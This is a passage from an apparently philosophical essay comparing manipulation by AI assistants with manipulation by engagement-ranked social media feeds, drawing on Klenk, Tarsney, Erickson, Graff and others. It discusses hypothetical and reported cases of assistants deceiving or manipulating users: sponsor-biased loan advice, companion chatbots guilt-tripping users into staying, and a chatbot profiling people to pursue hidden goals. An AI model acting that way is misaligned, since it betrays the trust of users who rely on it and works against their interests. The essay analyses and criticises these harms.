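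Even so, separate advertisements can recreate a feed's incentive to prolong use, since longer conversations have room for more of them. Companies also have a commercial reason to limit advertising. Nearly half of the consumers in the survey thought it would undermine a chatbot's credibility, and a company that lost its users' trust might lose subscribers too.

Barcay's history is therefore a good reason to expect that the third premise will come to apply to more assistants, but it doesn't establish that any company already trains its assistant on advertising revenue. Barcay expects assistants to be more dangerous than feeds, because people reveal their insecurities to assistants in conversation.

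### How much counts as manipulation

Critics can object that Klenk's account counts almost everyone as a manipulator. It covers detergent advertisements, chocolate at bedtime and school cafeterias that put the salad first, and he allows that it may also cover coercion. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* he even suggested that some software might be manipulative by its nature. A program may learn that people between 25 and 30 are often interested in travelling, but it can't understand from that correlation why any of them should travel. He argued that software can't aim to reveal reasons if it can't understand them.

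By 2024 Klenk saw this as a risk for his own account, since a concept of manipulation that applied to all generative AI could not separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. His functional interpretation of aims offers a solution. A bus timetable's function is to tell passengers when they have reason to be at the stop, even though it understands nothing. Software could have a similar function without understanding reasons, as a recommender would if it ranked medical trials by how well they suited a patient's condition. The 2020 argument also fits current assistants poorly, because they can set out the case for and against a loan and respond to a borrower's objections.

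Entertainment is a harder case. A comedian chooses jokes because they make people laugh, and it would be absurd to call this manipulation. Perhaps the fact that a clip is funny is a reason to watch it. If so, a service that selected clips for being funny would be revealing reasons to its users. An engagement ranker would still be different, because it would play any clip that kept people watching, funny or not. But this reply depends on knowing what counts as revealing a reason, and Klenk accepts that this part of his account needs more work.

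Klenk also replies more directly that manipulation need not be wrong all things considered. Many sellers don't aim to reveal their customers' reasons, and we can call them manipulative without thinking they have done anything terrible. This makes the definition easier to accept, but it weakens the case for continuity. If a parent offering chocolate also has the property that feeds and assistants share, that property cannot explain why anyone should object strongly to feeds or assistants. A defender of continuity would have to add something that makes feeds and assistants worse, such as the number of people affected or how vulnerable they are, and the two may well differ in those respects.

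The influence-centred account covers fewer cases, because it requires an influence that bypasses rational decision-making. But it is hard to say which influences do that, since harmless habits and ordinary trust also work without much deliberation.

### Explaining what a system did

Both accounts make manipulation depend on why a system produced its output, which is difficult to find out for a neural network with billions of parameters. The output alone doesn't reveal the reason. Klenk notes that "you promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. Similarly, someone who reads a companion chatbot's plea in a transcript can't tell whether it came from a reward for long sessions or from imitation of human goodbyes.

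Klenk answers that investigators can draw reasonable conclusions from a company's business model, its stated aims and its actual strategy. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots that adapt to their users, similarly treats intentional manipulation as primarily a matter of design. If a company builds in goals such as maximising engagement or compliance, it has put influence ahead of the user's interests before she meets the robot. Evaluators must therefore not only detect influence but also compare it with the user's own goals and the designer's objectives.

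Such evidence may be all that Klenk's account requires for a feed, because the same kind of score determines every post's place. An assistant's training usually combines several rewards. One may favour accuracy and another raters' approval, and a plea could result from either, from a reward for return visits, or from none of them. Retention tests are ambiguous too. A company might keep a new version because it answers faster, and that version might also happen to make the plea.

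A developer could test this without tracing the plea through the network. It could train two copies of a model, one with a reward for return visits and one without, and count how often each pleads with users who try to leave. If only the first copy pleaded regularly, the reward would very probably be the cause. Outsiders can rarely run this experiment on a commercial model, so they would need the company's records of what it rewarded in training and why it chose one version over another.

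## Second view: an assistant's manipulation is worse because users trust it as an adviser

Someone can accept that feeds and assistants are both indifferent to their users' reasons and still think the assistant does something worse. A stranger who talks a widow into a bad investment has manipulated her. If her accountant does it, he has also betrayed her, because she went to him for protection against that. On the second view, an assistant that manipulates its user is like the accountant, and a feed is more like the stranger.

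In *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, Erickson (2026) describes people who trust an AI agent that seems supportive but pursues goals at odds with their own. The harms he lists include covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance. Feeds can cause all of these harms too, so if assistants are worse, the trust must explain why. The case for a difference rests on four features of assistants, some much more important than others: they speak to the user, act as advisers, adapt to her in private and seem to care about her.

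### Speaking to the user

When an assistant tells a borrower that a loan suits her, she may believe it simply because the assistant said so. The software in the feed case shows the user photographs of a party, and she draws her own conclusions about her friendships. The software itself makes no claims about her life. An assistant can also tell a user something false in its own words, whereas most of the lies in a feed come from the people who post there.

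Assistants may be unusually easy to believe. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a system can sound confident and warm whether or not it is competent, so people learn little from the signs they use to judge a human speaker. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) goes further and offers the hypothesis that the process of making chatbots useful may give them qualities that bypass the checks people evolved to apply to what others tell them.

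But a selection of true statements can mislead people just as thoroughly. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, imagines a news channel that reports an endless series of crimes by members of one group. The channel never says the group is especially criminal, but many viewers will conclude that it is. A feed could create the same impression, and so could an assistant, by choosing which facts to mention.

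Because an assistant speaks, the user can also defend herself by questioning it. Owain Evans and his colleagues, whose proposal Tarsney discusses, suggest asking it whether a day of independent research would significantly change her mind. Tarsney replies that a capable system might discourage the right questions or answer them misleadingly without saying anything clearly false. An unwary user might not think to ask. A borrower who already trusts her assistant has little reason to cross-examine it, so the danger in its speech comes largely from her trust.

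### Taking the role of an adviser

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of trust. Competence trust is the belief that an assistant can do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust is the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments toward the user. In the adviser case, the borrower's competence trust may be justified, since the assistant could have found her the cheapest loan, but her alignment trust may be mistaken. The paper's example is a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her, when it is designed to favour flights and hotels from companies that have paid for access.

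They draw on a standard definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions whether or not one can monitor them. This helps explain why betrayal is a further wrong. An adviser is of little use to someone who still checks everything, and if the borrower compares every lender herself, she hardly needs the assistant. A company that offers to do the comparing and then sells the recommendation to a lender exploits a vulnerability that it encouraged. People rely on feeds too, but mostly for entertainment, and few users expect a feed to alert them when they would be better off stopping.

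Some philosophers object that people can rely on machines but cannot properly trust them, because trust is appropriate only toward someone with motives and commitments. Gabriel and colleagues answer that people may still experience the relationship as one of trust, and that trust in a system can derive from trust in those who built it. The second answer is enough for this view, because the company can make a commitment and break it even if the assistant has no commitments.

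It is harder to say what role a general-purpose assistant has. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) note that the norms for a relationship depend on its role and context, and that users move freely between roles. A child learning to code with an AI tutor may begin to confide in it and expect emotional support. If the company never offered that support, it is unclear whether the company has betrayed her by not providing it. Similarly, if a bank makes clear that its website's chatbot is there to sell the bank's own loans, a customer who expects impartial advice has misunderstood.

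The betrayal argument therefore leaves out some assistants, and it also covers some people who post on feeds. A follower who has watched an influencer for years may trust her recommendations as they would a friend's. If the influencer hides a payment from a skincare company, she betrays her followers just as the assistant betrays the borrower. A defender of the second view should accept this, because it was the influencer who asked for trust. But a platform that knows about the payment and promotes the video anyway shares the blame.

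Personalised feeds are a more serious objection, because users may come to trust the selection itself. The Consilience Project's *Social Media Enables Undue Influence* argues that social networks already influence people's behaviour more than their nation's ideals and laws do. Someone who gets all her news from one feed may assume that she would have seen anything important. If the operator encourages that assumption while burying stories about itself, she has good reason to feel betrayed. On this view, manipulation is worse when a company has invited people to rely on its judgement about what is good for them or what they need to know. Companies do this more often with assistants than with feeds, but the difference is one of degree. In the feed case as described, the operator has not invited the user to rely on its judgement in this way.

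### Adapting in private

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a chatbot called Day that kept a detailed psychological profile of each participant and used it to guide their conversations. One profile listed deep-seated guilt, a profound sense of obligation, a habit of being generous at the person's own expense, and a good response to gentle probing and validation. It included a recommendation to support the person's self-compassion, but a salesperson could use the same notes to make refusal feel selfish. When one participant learned that Day had been following programmed goals, they said, "I had no clue".

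This kind of influence is difficult to catch. Anyone can complain about a misleading billboard, but only the borrower sees the reply an assistant writes for her, and she can't see what it tells other people. If it mentions low monthly payments but leaves out the total cost whenever a user says they are short of money, she won't notice the pattern.

Feeds also adapt in private, since they rank posts using each user's history. In the feed case, the software exploits loneliness that the user may never have admitted to anyone. Some people will find this more invasive than an assistant's use of what she chose to tell it. She can also show a friend the transcript of a conversation, while her feed may have changed by the time she tries to show it to anyone.

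The difference is why the company has the information. A patient tells her doctor how much she drinks so that he can treat her, and he would wrong her if he used it to sell her wine. A borrower tells an assistant about her debts because she wants help with them. If the assistant draws on what she said to work out how expensive a loan she is desperate enough to accept, it uses her request for help against her. Someone who lingers on a photograph in a feed hasn't confided in anyone. Private adaptation can therefore make a betrayal worse, but without a relationship of trust it does little to distinguish assistants from feeds.

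### Simulating care

Assuming that assistants aren't conscious, Manzini and colleagues argue that an assistant can imitate caring for its user but can't actually care for her if caring involves feeling concern. They also point out that the relationship is one-sided, because an assistant can play on a user's emotions but her disappointment or anger can't hurt it. A companion chatbot that guilt-trips a user doesn't have to live with her resentment, as a friend usually would, even if the company that owns it eventually loses a customer.

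The appearance of care can change what people do. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), participants felt safe sharing information because their AI partners were attentive and did not judge them. *Generative Confidants* (2026) reports that chatbots giving emotional support claimed to have feelings and frequently reminded people that they were available. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) found in a seven-day experiment that people trusted an AI partner more than a human one and were more willing to try an app the AI suggested.

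Even so, the absence of feeling can't be the whole problem. Nurses are often kind to patients they dislike, and a tired therapist may feel very little while a client cries. We don't usually call this deception, because their kindness comes with a commitment to look after the person. It seems right to judge assistants by whether their warmth comes with a similar commitment. If a company reliably puts its users' interests first, its chatbot's warmth may mislead them about what the chatbot feels but give them a fairly accurate idea of how it will treat them. If the company keeps the plea in the companion case because it lengthens sessions, the user may be wrong about both what the chatbot feels and how it will treat them.

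Many users would reply that they know the friend is artificial, and for some of them this is a good reply. A reader can cry over a character in a novel without being wronged by the novelist, and an adult can enjoy a pretend friend in the same way. But knowing that something is software doesn't always stop people from responding to it socially. Some of the people in *Digital Companionship* (2025) admitted to "automatically treating ChatGPT as a person" although they knew it was an AI.

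Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, explain this with the media scholar Simone Natale's idea of "banal deception", in which an ordinary, easy-to-use technology misleads people partly because they fill in the gaps with their own social expectations. If users help to deceive themselves, it is harder to decide how much to blame the company. Narwane and her colleagues hope that people who recognise their own part in the deception will be better able to resist it.

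But a user can know what a chatbot is without knowing whose interests it serves. The participant who was surprised by Day's goals need not have mistaken it for a person. In *AI and My Values* (2026), even people who could read an AI's reasoning could not judge whether its explanations served them or some hidden aim. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) reports a study in which people rated flattering answers as more trustworthy than balanced ones and could not tell them apart. Labelling a chatbot as artificial therefore answers the complaint that it pretends to be human, but it does not excuse a company that uses a user's friendship with it to sell things.

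### Tarsney's stricter standard for AI

Tarsney argues that we should hold AI-generated content to stricter standards against deception and manipulation than we hold people to. He compares AI with people, not assistants with feeds, but part of his argument supports the second view.

People tolerate a lot of mild deception from one another. A lawyer may tell a jury she is confident they will find her client innocent when she isn't. A car manufacturer may advertise a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. Tarsney thinks we can tolerate this because we expect it and understand human psychology well enough to adjust for it. People are also similar enough in intelligence and eloquence that subtle tricks rarely give anyone an overwhelming advantage.

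Tarsney doubts that these protections will work against AI. A system can write personalised messages to millions of people, and it may learn to persuade them very effectively while meeting the standards of honesty we apply to humans. People may also trust it far more than they trust advertisers. Tarsney says he follows navigation apps so blindly that they could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants, and he expects people to rely on AI assistants in the same way for many other tasks. The worry about scale applies equally to feeds, but the navigation example supports the second view because the driver lets the app choose the route and no longer checks its choice.

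Strict rules would be hard to apply if they required proof of what an AI system believed or intended, so Tarsney defines deception and manipulation by their effects on people, which he says matter "regardless of what's going on inside its head". By contrast, Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, holds that a system capable of deception must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals.

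Tarsney also wants to avoid paternalism. If the rules required AI to bring people to the correct beliefs, a system might hide evidence about vaccine side effects to convince them, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. Developers or regulators would then be deciding what everyone should believe and value. Tarsney's solution is to ask what the person herself would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions", which have two parts:

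1. Someone has presented her with all the publicly available information that is relevant to the question or choice.
2. She has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

The conditions are only semi-ideal because she may still overlook something or reason badly. Tarsney accepts this so that researchers can test what real people decide in roughly these conditions, without first agreeing on what a perfectly rational person would do.

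A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the person's behaviour further from what she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. It is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to do the same to her beliefs. The standard is what she would endorse, in those conditions, for herself as she actually is. If she had all the facts, she would not need to do more research, but she might still think that her less informed self should do some before signing anything.

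### The adviser case under Tarsney's definition

Suppose the borrower would have taken a loan from her own bank at 9% interest if she hadn't asked the assistant. The sponsor charges 8%, and a third lender charges 6% on otherwise identical terms. The assistant recommends the sponsor, and she follows its advice.

Tarsney compares the option a statement leads someone to choose with the one she would have chosen without it. The recommendation leads the borrower to take a loan at 8% instead of 9%, which she would prefer with full information, so by this test it is not manipulative, even though a better recommendation would have got her the loan at 6%. But if she had been about to sign for the 6% loan when she asked, the same recommendation would be manipulative. This is awkward, because the assistant does the same thing for the same reason in both cases.

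The definition of deception partly solves the problem. Suppose she first thought there was a 20% chance that the sponsor's loan was the best available, and the recommendation raised this to 80%. If she had seen all the lenders' rates, she would have put the chance close to zero. The recommendation moved her belief in the wrong direction, so it is deceptive whichever loan she would otherwise have taken.

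If the sponsor's loan is the cheapest, the recommendation doesn't mislead her about the loan or the choice. El-Sayed and colleagues would still find process harm here, but Tarsney focuses on what the influence leads to. He sees nothing wrong with bypassing someone's deliberation if, for example, the source is so trustworthy that she just takes its advice and makes a choice she would endorse.

The assistant might still deceive her about whether its advice was impartial. But semi-ideal conditions include only publicly available information, so even under those conditions she might not learn of a secret contract with the sponsor. The definition can therefore miss the betrayal that matters most to the second view. An accountant who takes a bribe betrays the client even if he happens to recommend the right investment.

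On Tarsney's account, manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, so a label disclosing the payment matters only if it changes what the borrower believes or does. If she reads the label and still gives up a 6% loan for one at 8%, the recommendation remains manipulative.

He wrote the definition for statements by AI systems, but it extends easily to feeds. If the user in the feed case would otherwise have put her phone down, and on reflection would have preferred to, the ranking has moved her away from a choice she would endorse. This extended definition fits the first view better than the second. His support for the second view comes from his remarks about trust.

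### Transparency and defensive systems

Evaluators could in principle measure how misleading a model is by comparing what people choose before using it, after using it and after careful research. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work per model, and companies can cheaply produce many variants. He therefore proposes two other safeguards.

He calls the first "extreme transparency". AI-generated content would have to identify the exact version of the model, the prompt that produced it and the full, unedited output. In the adviser case, the prompt would show the sponsor's influence if the company had written an instruction to favour its loans, but not if it had trained that preference into the model. The rule would also be difficult to enforce. Tarsney says that hidden marks in generated text are hard to make durable, especially in short passages, so he prefers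 that companies keep records of what their models produce. Record-keeping works much less well once anyone can download a powerful model and run it privately.

The second safeguard is a defensive system, a separate AI that checks other systems' statements and adds missing context. It might show the 6% loan beside the assistant's recommendation. Governments could require such systems, companies could agree to use them, or charities could offer them as browser plug-ins. Tarsney thinks they would have a natural advantage, because it is generally easier to lead people toward what they would believe on reflection than away from it, and because liars have to keep their story consistent.

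He accepts that this advantage has limits. A powerful system might need only one or two successful deceptions to do serious damage. A defensive system also has no obvious natural advantage at detecting a general tendency to mislead, which is a different task from correcting a particular statement. It must itself be accurate, and if the law requires people to use it, they need strong assurance that it is politically neutral. The borrower would then have to trust the defensive system as she once trusted the assistant.

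Neither safeguard helps much in the companion case. A defensive system could add a note that the chatbot won't suffer if the user leaves, but he may already know that and feel guilty anyway.

### A duty of loyalty

The law has long treated lawyers and doctors as fiduciaries, who must act in the best interests of the people who have to rely on their expertise. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that companies should have a similar duty when they design chatbots that behave like human advisers. The core of this duty is loyalty, which forbids an adviser to profit at the client's expense without the client's consent.

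A doctor who has a financial interest in a drug should tell patients about it when she suggests they join a trial of that drug. Under Erickson's proposal, an assistant whose platform had been funded by payday lenders would likewise have to disclose this when a user asked about small-business loans. The assistant might have to decline to answer if the conflict of interest were serious enough. The company behind the assistant could not sell or exploit what users had told it in ways that harmed them. It could still try to increase engagement, but only where this didn't conflict with users' interests.

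Erickson bases the duty on human-like design, which encourages people to see understanding and competence in the system. The law professor Jack Balkin had already proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries" because of the power their data gives them, but that reasoning also covers feed operators. Erickson's version applies more specifically to assistants, though it may put too much weight on how human they seem. If a company sells a borrower biased loan advice and tells her it is for her benefit, it betrays her even when the advice comes in a flat, mechanical voice.

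Erickson argues that even if a tool can't owe anyone loyalty, the company that makes it can. He thinks the duty would be workable because law firms and medical practices manage with similar ones. He gives more weight to the objection that a loyal assistant would become overbearing. An assistant should probably answer questions about vaping products with a warning about the risks, but it should refuse requests for help with self-harm. He leaves open exactly where to draw the line between these cases, and suggests considering how severe, likely and immediate the harm is and whether it affects other people.

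Manzini and colleagues are more cautious about the comparison with medicine. They hold that appropriate relationships with assistants should respect benefit, personal growth, autonomy and care. They think the moral reasons behind professional duties plausibly apply to developers when people depend on an assistant for essential needs, though they don't claim that the duties themselves apply directly. For example, a visually impaired person might turn down a place on an assistance programme because her AI assistant already helps her get around. If the company then discontinued the assistant, it would have a responsibility to protect her from the consequences. They also warn that loyalty to one user should not do too much harm to everyone else.

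Gabriel and colleagues point out that the comparison with doctors is imperfect. Doctors generally share their patients' goal of better health and work within a long tradition of professional standards, while AI developers have other goals that may conflict with their users' interests. These differences make loyalty harder to achieve, but they are also why users might need a legal duty to protect them.

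Under a duty of loyalty, the hidden payment in the adviser case would be wrong even if the sponsor's loan were the cheapest, a situation Tarsney's definition may not cover. The duty would not apply to the feed case unless the operator had offered to look after its users' interests. That makes the assistant's conduct worse in one respect, but it doesn't show that assistants do more damage overall. Manzini and colleagues suggest that assistants could be a healthier object of attention than social media. A company that betrays a few borrowers might also do less harm than one that takes an hour a day from millions of people who never trusted it.

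## Third view: capturing attention is a separate and larger wrong

On the third view, a platform operator that takes an hour a day from people may wrong them more seriously than an assistant that gives bad advice, even if they never trusted the operator and so weren't betrayed by it.

Imagine a feed that shows its user only worthwhile things. Every article is accurate, she would enjoy every event the feed advertises, and the software picks each post because it gives her a good reason to read on. She had set aside her evenings to learn French, and after six months with this feed she has learned almost none. Klenk's account does not count this as manipulation, because the feed is designed to show her reasons. If something is still wrong with what the feed does to her, it must be a different wrong.

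Philosophers who defend this view disagree about what the wrong is. Some describe it as a loss of autonomy and others as exploitation, a toxic market or unaccountable power. They write mainly about platforms, so it is not obvious what their arguments imply for assistants.

### Graff's autonomy-risk account

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, tells a story much like the feed case. Alice spends an evening on a site called Sharely, which shows her photographs of her friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with staying in. An advertisement for a ticket seller then appears, and she buys tickets to see a band she only vaguely likes. The algorithm has learned that people like Alice click on these advertisements after seeing photographs of friends at parties, especially in the evening.

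Graff thinks manipulation is the wrong charge here. The standard accounts run into the problem of intent, and Pepp and her colleagues' account requires an explanation of the software's output. A company shouldn't escape blame because nobody can explain its algorithm. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk summarise a related suggestion from Barnhill that when people call an influence manipulative, it may be more productive to ask what worries them about it than whether the word is right.

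On Graff's alternative, online influence is pro tanto wrongful if it meets two conditions:

1. It predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy.
2. The influencer could refrain from it.

This view treats the wrong as a kind of negligence, so exposing people to the risk is enough to wrong them. Someone who exposes tenants to asbestos wrongs them whether or not any of them develops cancer. Similarly, a critic of Sharely doesn't need to prove that Alice's purchase wasn't really her own choice, only that the site predictably makes purchases that aren't the buyer's own choice likely.

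### What autonomy requires

On one influential theory, which philosophers have adapted from Harry Frankfurt's work on free will, a person's autonomy depends on how her desires fit together. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't is not autonomous in that respect, while one who is happy to want it may be. But a person's upbringing can shape all her desires at once. A wife who has learned to put her husband's wishes before her own, and who wholeheartedly approves of doing so, has no inner conflict, yet it seems strange to call her autonomous.

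Other theories therefore add requirements from outside the person's mind. Procedural theories require that she acquired her desires in an acceptable way, and not, for example, through indoctrination. Substantive theories rule out some choices, such as selling oneself into slavery, regardless of how the person came to make them.

Graff's first condition, which is neutral between these two approaches, is that an autonomous person must be able, often enough, to act for genuine reasons. If a dentist can cure a patient's toothache, that is a genuine reason for him to visit her, even if he doesn't know she can. If he visits because he believes she can help, but she bribed her way through dental school and can't, he is acting on something he has mistaken for a reason.

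The second condition comes from Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person is part author of her own life. Someone could always act for good reasons and still drift from one attractive option to the next. To direct her life, she must also choose in a way that fits her commitments. Alice has several good ways to spend an evening, but once she has decided to learn French, studying matters to her in a way it didn't before.

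Commitments can be varied, and they can change. Graff asks only that Alice follow up on her decision or knowingly give it up, and one missed evening makes little difference. But it is hard for an outsider to tell whether this condition is met. If Alice enjoys the concert, starts going to more, and forgets about French, the feed may have derailed her plans, or it may have helped her find something she likes better.

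### How feeds threaten both conditions

Fake news undermines the first condition directly, because a falsehood can look like a reason but can't count in favour of anything. An advertisement that plays on an irrational fear does something similar. Graff also cites research suggesting that excessive use of social media may weaken attention and memory, which people need to work out what reasons they have.

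These effects are likely because companies train the software to make users stay longer and click more, whatever the users' reasons. Moderators can remove false posts, but they would have to know more about a user than they should to notice that a true post exploits her weakness on a particular evening.

Explanations might help. Suppose Sharely told Alice that her activity suggested an interest in livelier evenings, and on reflection she agreed. She would then be going to the concert for a reason. But she might still be neglecting her French, because a passing mood can make some reasons seem more important than they will tomorrow. A feed can create such a mood, or detect one and show her an advertisement that suits it while it lasts.

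People capture each other's attention too, often innocently. In an example from Noggle, someone describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. Graff extends the example by supposing that the listener has thought for a long time about where to give his limited money and has settled on protecting nature. If the speaker knows this, the appeal is more troubling, although starvation is still a good reason to give.

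Sharely's software detects moods from scrolling and cursor movements and exploits them whenever that is profitable. It has no information about Alice's French, but its owner can predict that it will often push people away from their plans, whatever those plans are. The most profitable reasons are very unlikely to be the ones each user cares about most.

This is a plausible prediction, but Graff presents the examples as illustrations and leaves a thorough review of the evidence to later work. The comparison with asbestos therefore slightly overstates the evidence, since researchers have measured how asbestos affects cancer rates. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen also object that people often act irrationally without a platform's influence. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees and that feeds add to the ordinary risks of life by targeting individual weaknesses. Whether they add much is an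 empirical question, and people's difficulty in limiting their own use is part of the evidence.

### Attention as a precondition of agency

Williams (2018) writes in *The Citizen is the Product* that "we pay attention with the lives we might have lived." He means that when people attend to one thing, they give up everything else they could have attended to. An extra hour on social media may take the place of a good night's sleep, and another episode of a series may take the place of a talk with an anxious child.

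Williams extends the word "attention" to cover three capacities. The "spotlight" is the awareness someone needs for the task in front of her, such as writing an email. The "starlight" is her ability to act on longer-term goals and values, and the "daylight" is her capacity to decide, through reflection and reasoning, what those goals should be. A notification that interrupts the email interferes only with the spotlight, while a habit that keeps her from practising the piano for years interferes with the starlight. He offers the scheme as a useful metaphor, not a scientific theory.

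The scheme suggests why capturing attention might be the larger wrong. Jennings, in *The death and rebirth of attention*, holds that people would have no agency or autonomy without the ability to organise the world through attention. A biased loan recommendation distorts one decision, but someone who has lost control of her attention may make worse decisions about many things, including whether to check the recommendation. Williams adds that freedom of speech means little without freedom of attention, and that democracy depends on citizens being able to form a will of their own. Social media also takes up a large amount of time, about two and a half hours a day per person worldwide according to Jongepier and Klenk.

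A loss of attention can be minor even though attention is a precondition of agency. Sleep is a precondition too, but a noisy neighbour who keeps someone awake for an hour wrongs her less than an adviser who causes her to lose her savings. Capturing attention is worse than bad advice only when it is extensive enough to change how someone runs her life, or when small losses to millions of people add up to something worse than large losses to a few.

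The complaint also depends on who influences people's choice of what to attend to, and for what purpose. It can't just be that people give up alternatives, because every activity requires that. The talk with the anxious child also takes time from sleep. *The attention market* (2026) argues that the market trades in an ability to influence people's attention, somewhat as the labour market trades in an ability to influence how they work. If the comparison holds, the trade in attention could be acceptable on some terms, since most people don't think employment is wrong in itself.

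### Addiction and exploitation

Bhargava and Velasquez, in *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, argue more narrowly that social media companies design their products in ways that addict people. Some features give unpredictable rewards. For example, a user who pulls down the screen to refresh it may or may not find something new. Others use the desire for approval. Snapchat counts the consecutive days on which two friends have exchanged pictures, and teenagers can feel great pressure to keep the count going. Endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, where people used to decide whether to go on.

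They call a person addicted to an activity when it dominates her thoughts and changes her mood, she needs more of it over time, going without it distresses her, it causes conflict in her life, and she relapses after trying to stop. The argument therefore covers only some of the people who scroll for longer than they would like. Estimates of how many users fit this description of addiction vary widely, partly because researchers have used different tests.

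Bhargava and Velasquez argue that for those people, the harm affects things that human dignity requires, such as health, relationships and the ability to plan one's life. A company can't excuse this harm by pointing to the benefits of social media, because people could keep in touch without the addictive features.

They also think the method insults users. By using the platform, a user supplies the data that make it more addictive for her in particular, whereas a cigarette doesn't adapt to its smoker. Paternalism insults people by assuming they don't know what is good for them, but this insult is worse because it expresses the idea that their interests don't matter at all.

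Finally, the company exploits its users by profiting from their craving, and it can keep doing so because they can't easily avoid the internet. A recovering gambler can stay away from casinos, but a student recovering from social media addiction still needs a computer for her courses, and using it may revive the craving.

The exploitation argument is based on a continuing dependence that the company helped to create, which a single piece of biased advice usually doesn't involve. The insult is less distinctive of attention capture, because treating a user's interests as irrelevant is close to what Klenk calls indifference, and a companion chatbot that learned which pleas worked on a particular user would also be using him against himself.

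Bhargava and Velasquez's argument distinguishes between business models more clearly than between feeds and assistants. A cigarette company still profits if its customers throw the cigarettes away, and a streaming service can do well from subscribers who rarely watch. Judged by whether revenue depends on use, an assistant funded by a flat subscription is more like the streaming service, and one funded by advertising is more like a feed.

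### The attention economy as a noxious market

Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, evaluate the whole market in which people exchange their attention for services and companies auction that attention to advertisers. They use Debra Satz's work on why societies shouldn't tolerate certain markets, such as a market in votes, even if they are efficient. A market may be noxious because it severely harms individuals or damages society, or because participants are badly placed to make rational choices or need something too urgently to bargain over it. A high enough score on any one of these tests can make a market noxious, and Castro and Pham think the attention economy scores highly on all of them.

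Their evidence of weakened choice includes *Hooked*, Nir Eyal's guide for app designers. In the cycle it describes, a notification brings the user in, she does something simple in the hope of a reward, the reward varies in size, and she then adds a photo or a post that makes her likely to return. As evidence of urgent need, they point out that friends make plans and businesses reach customers on these platforms. By 2015, 97% of American high school seniors used social media, and a teenager who stayed away could miss much of her friends' social life.

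They compare social media with talk radio, which also sold advertising and attracted loyal audiences with one-sided commentary. Radio is easier to escape because it doesn't send notifications, and the next station can't tailor its programs to what the listener has just heard. These are differences of degree, but together they may be large.

Castro and Pham propose warnings like those on cigarette packets, and perhaps screen-time ratings for apps. These remedies don't fully address the problem they describe. A warning helps someone who doesn't know the risk, but a teenager whose friends organise everything on one app may understand the risk and still need the app. Castro and Pham hope that, as with smoking, better public understanding will gradually change habits and product design.

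Their argument supports regulation better than it supports the claim that a platform wrongs each of its users. Someone who enjoys ten minutes a day on a feed may have no complaint of her own, even if the market as a whole is harmful.

### Power over public communication

*Digital Domination* (Aytac 2022) is about what platforms can do to people as citizens. It uses Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, on which one party dominates a person if it can interfere with her choices and she doesn't control it. On this theory, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind.

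Social media companies have this kind of power over political speech. Twitter, for example, suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston nonprofit, after the group posted support for the Black Lives Matter movement. Companies can also interfere without removing anything. If their ranking rewards outrage, patient discussion with opponents takes more time and effort. Aytac would object just as much to an algorithm that pushed everyone towards civil debate, because citizens should choose for themselves how to engage with opponents. A citizen may reasonably want to discuss euthanasia patiently but refuse to treat racism as one more opinion.

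One objection is that social media gave ordinary people a public voice they never had. Aytac compares this to a loan, which gives a debtor new options but may give the creditor power over her. Leaving the platform isn't a good solution when so much public attention is concentrated there. Facebook's independent oversight board can overturn the company's content decisions, but it still depends on the company's goodwill.

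The evidence that ranking divides people into like-minded groups is mixed, and Aytac accepts that this part of the argument may apply only to some users. The objection to companies' power to silence people doesn't depend on that evidence. It also has little to do with how long anyone spends online, so it is a separate complaint from the one about capturing attention.

### The test cases and the time-saving assistant

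Graff's account fits the feed case closely. The operator can predict that posts that make people feel left out will sometimes keep them from doing what they had meant to do, and it could rank posts differently. The addiction argument applies only if the user is addicted. On Aytac's argument, the user's loneliness does not matter, because the operator would have the same power if it showed her cheerful posts.

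In the companion case, the user creates a stopping point by saying goodbye, and the companion's plea to stay undermines it, much as endless scrolling removes the bottom of a page. If such pleas predictably keep people from their sleep or their friends, the company is taking the same kind of risk with their autonomy as a feed operator. A flat subscription may give the company less reason to prolong conversations, but it doesn't change what the user loses.

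The adviser case takes only a few minutes, so it isn't attention capture, but Graff's first condition easily extends to it. The borrower treats the recommendation as evidence that the loan suits her, and if it reflects only the sponsor's payment, she has mistaken it for a reason. Even if this loan happens to be the cheapest, the practice exposes other borrowers to the risk. This makes it harder to defend the view that attention capture is a separate wrong, because an account meant for feeds also condemns biased advice. That view has to rest on the second condition, since a feed can crowd out someone's commitments even when everything it shows her gives her a good reason.

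An assistant that claims a refund while its user does something else saves her time and doesn't capture her attention, but it might still weaken her autonomy in other ways. Schuster and Lazar, in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, connect attention with moral skill. If noticing what matters takes practice, someone who lets an agent sort all her messages and news may get worse at it. Graff similarly expects the abilities that autonomy depends on to decline through lack of use. If millions of people relied on a few assistants for political information, the companies behind them could also have the power that worries Aytac without holding anyone's attention for long.

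### Books, games and friends

Many harmless things hold people's attention. In a discussion published by American Compass, one participant points out that writers also try to lure readers to the next sentence and the next page. A theory that implies a gripping novel wrongs its readers would be hard to accept.

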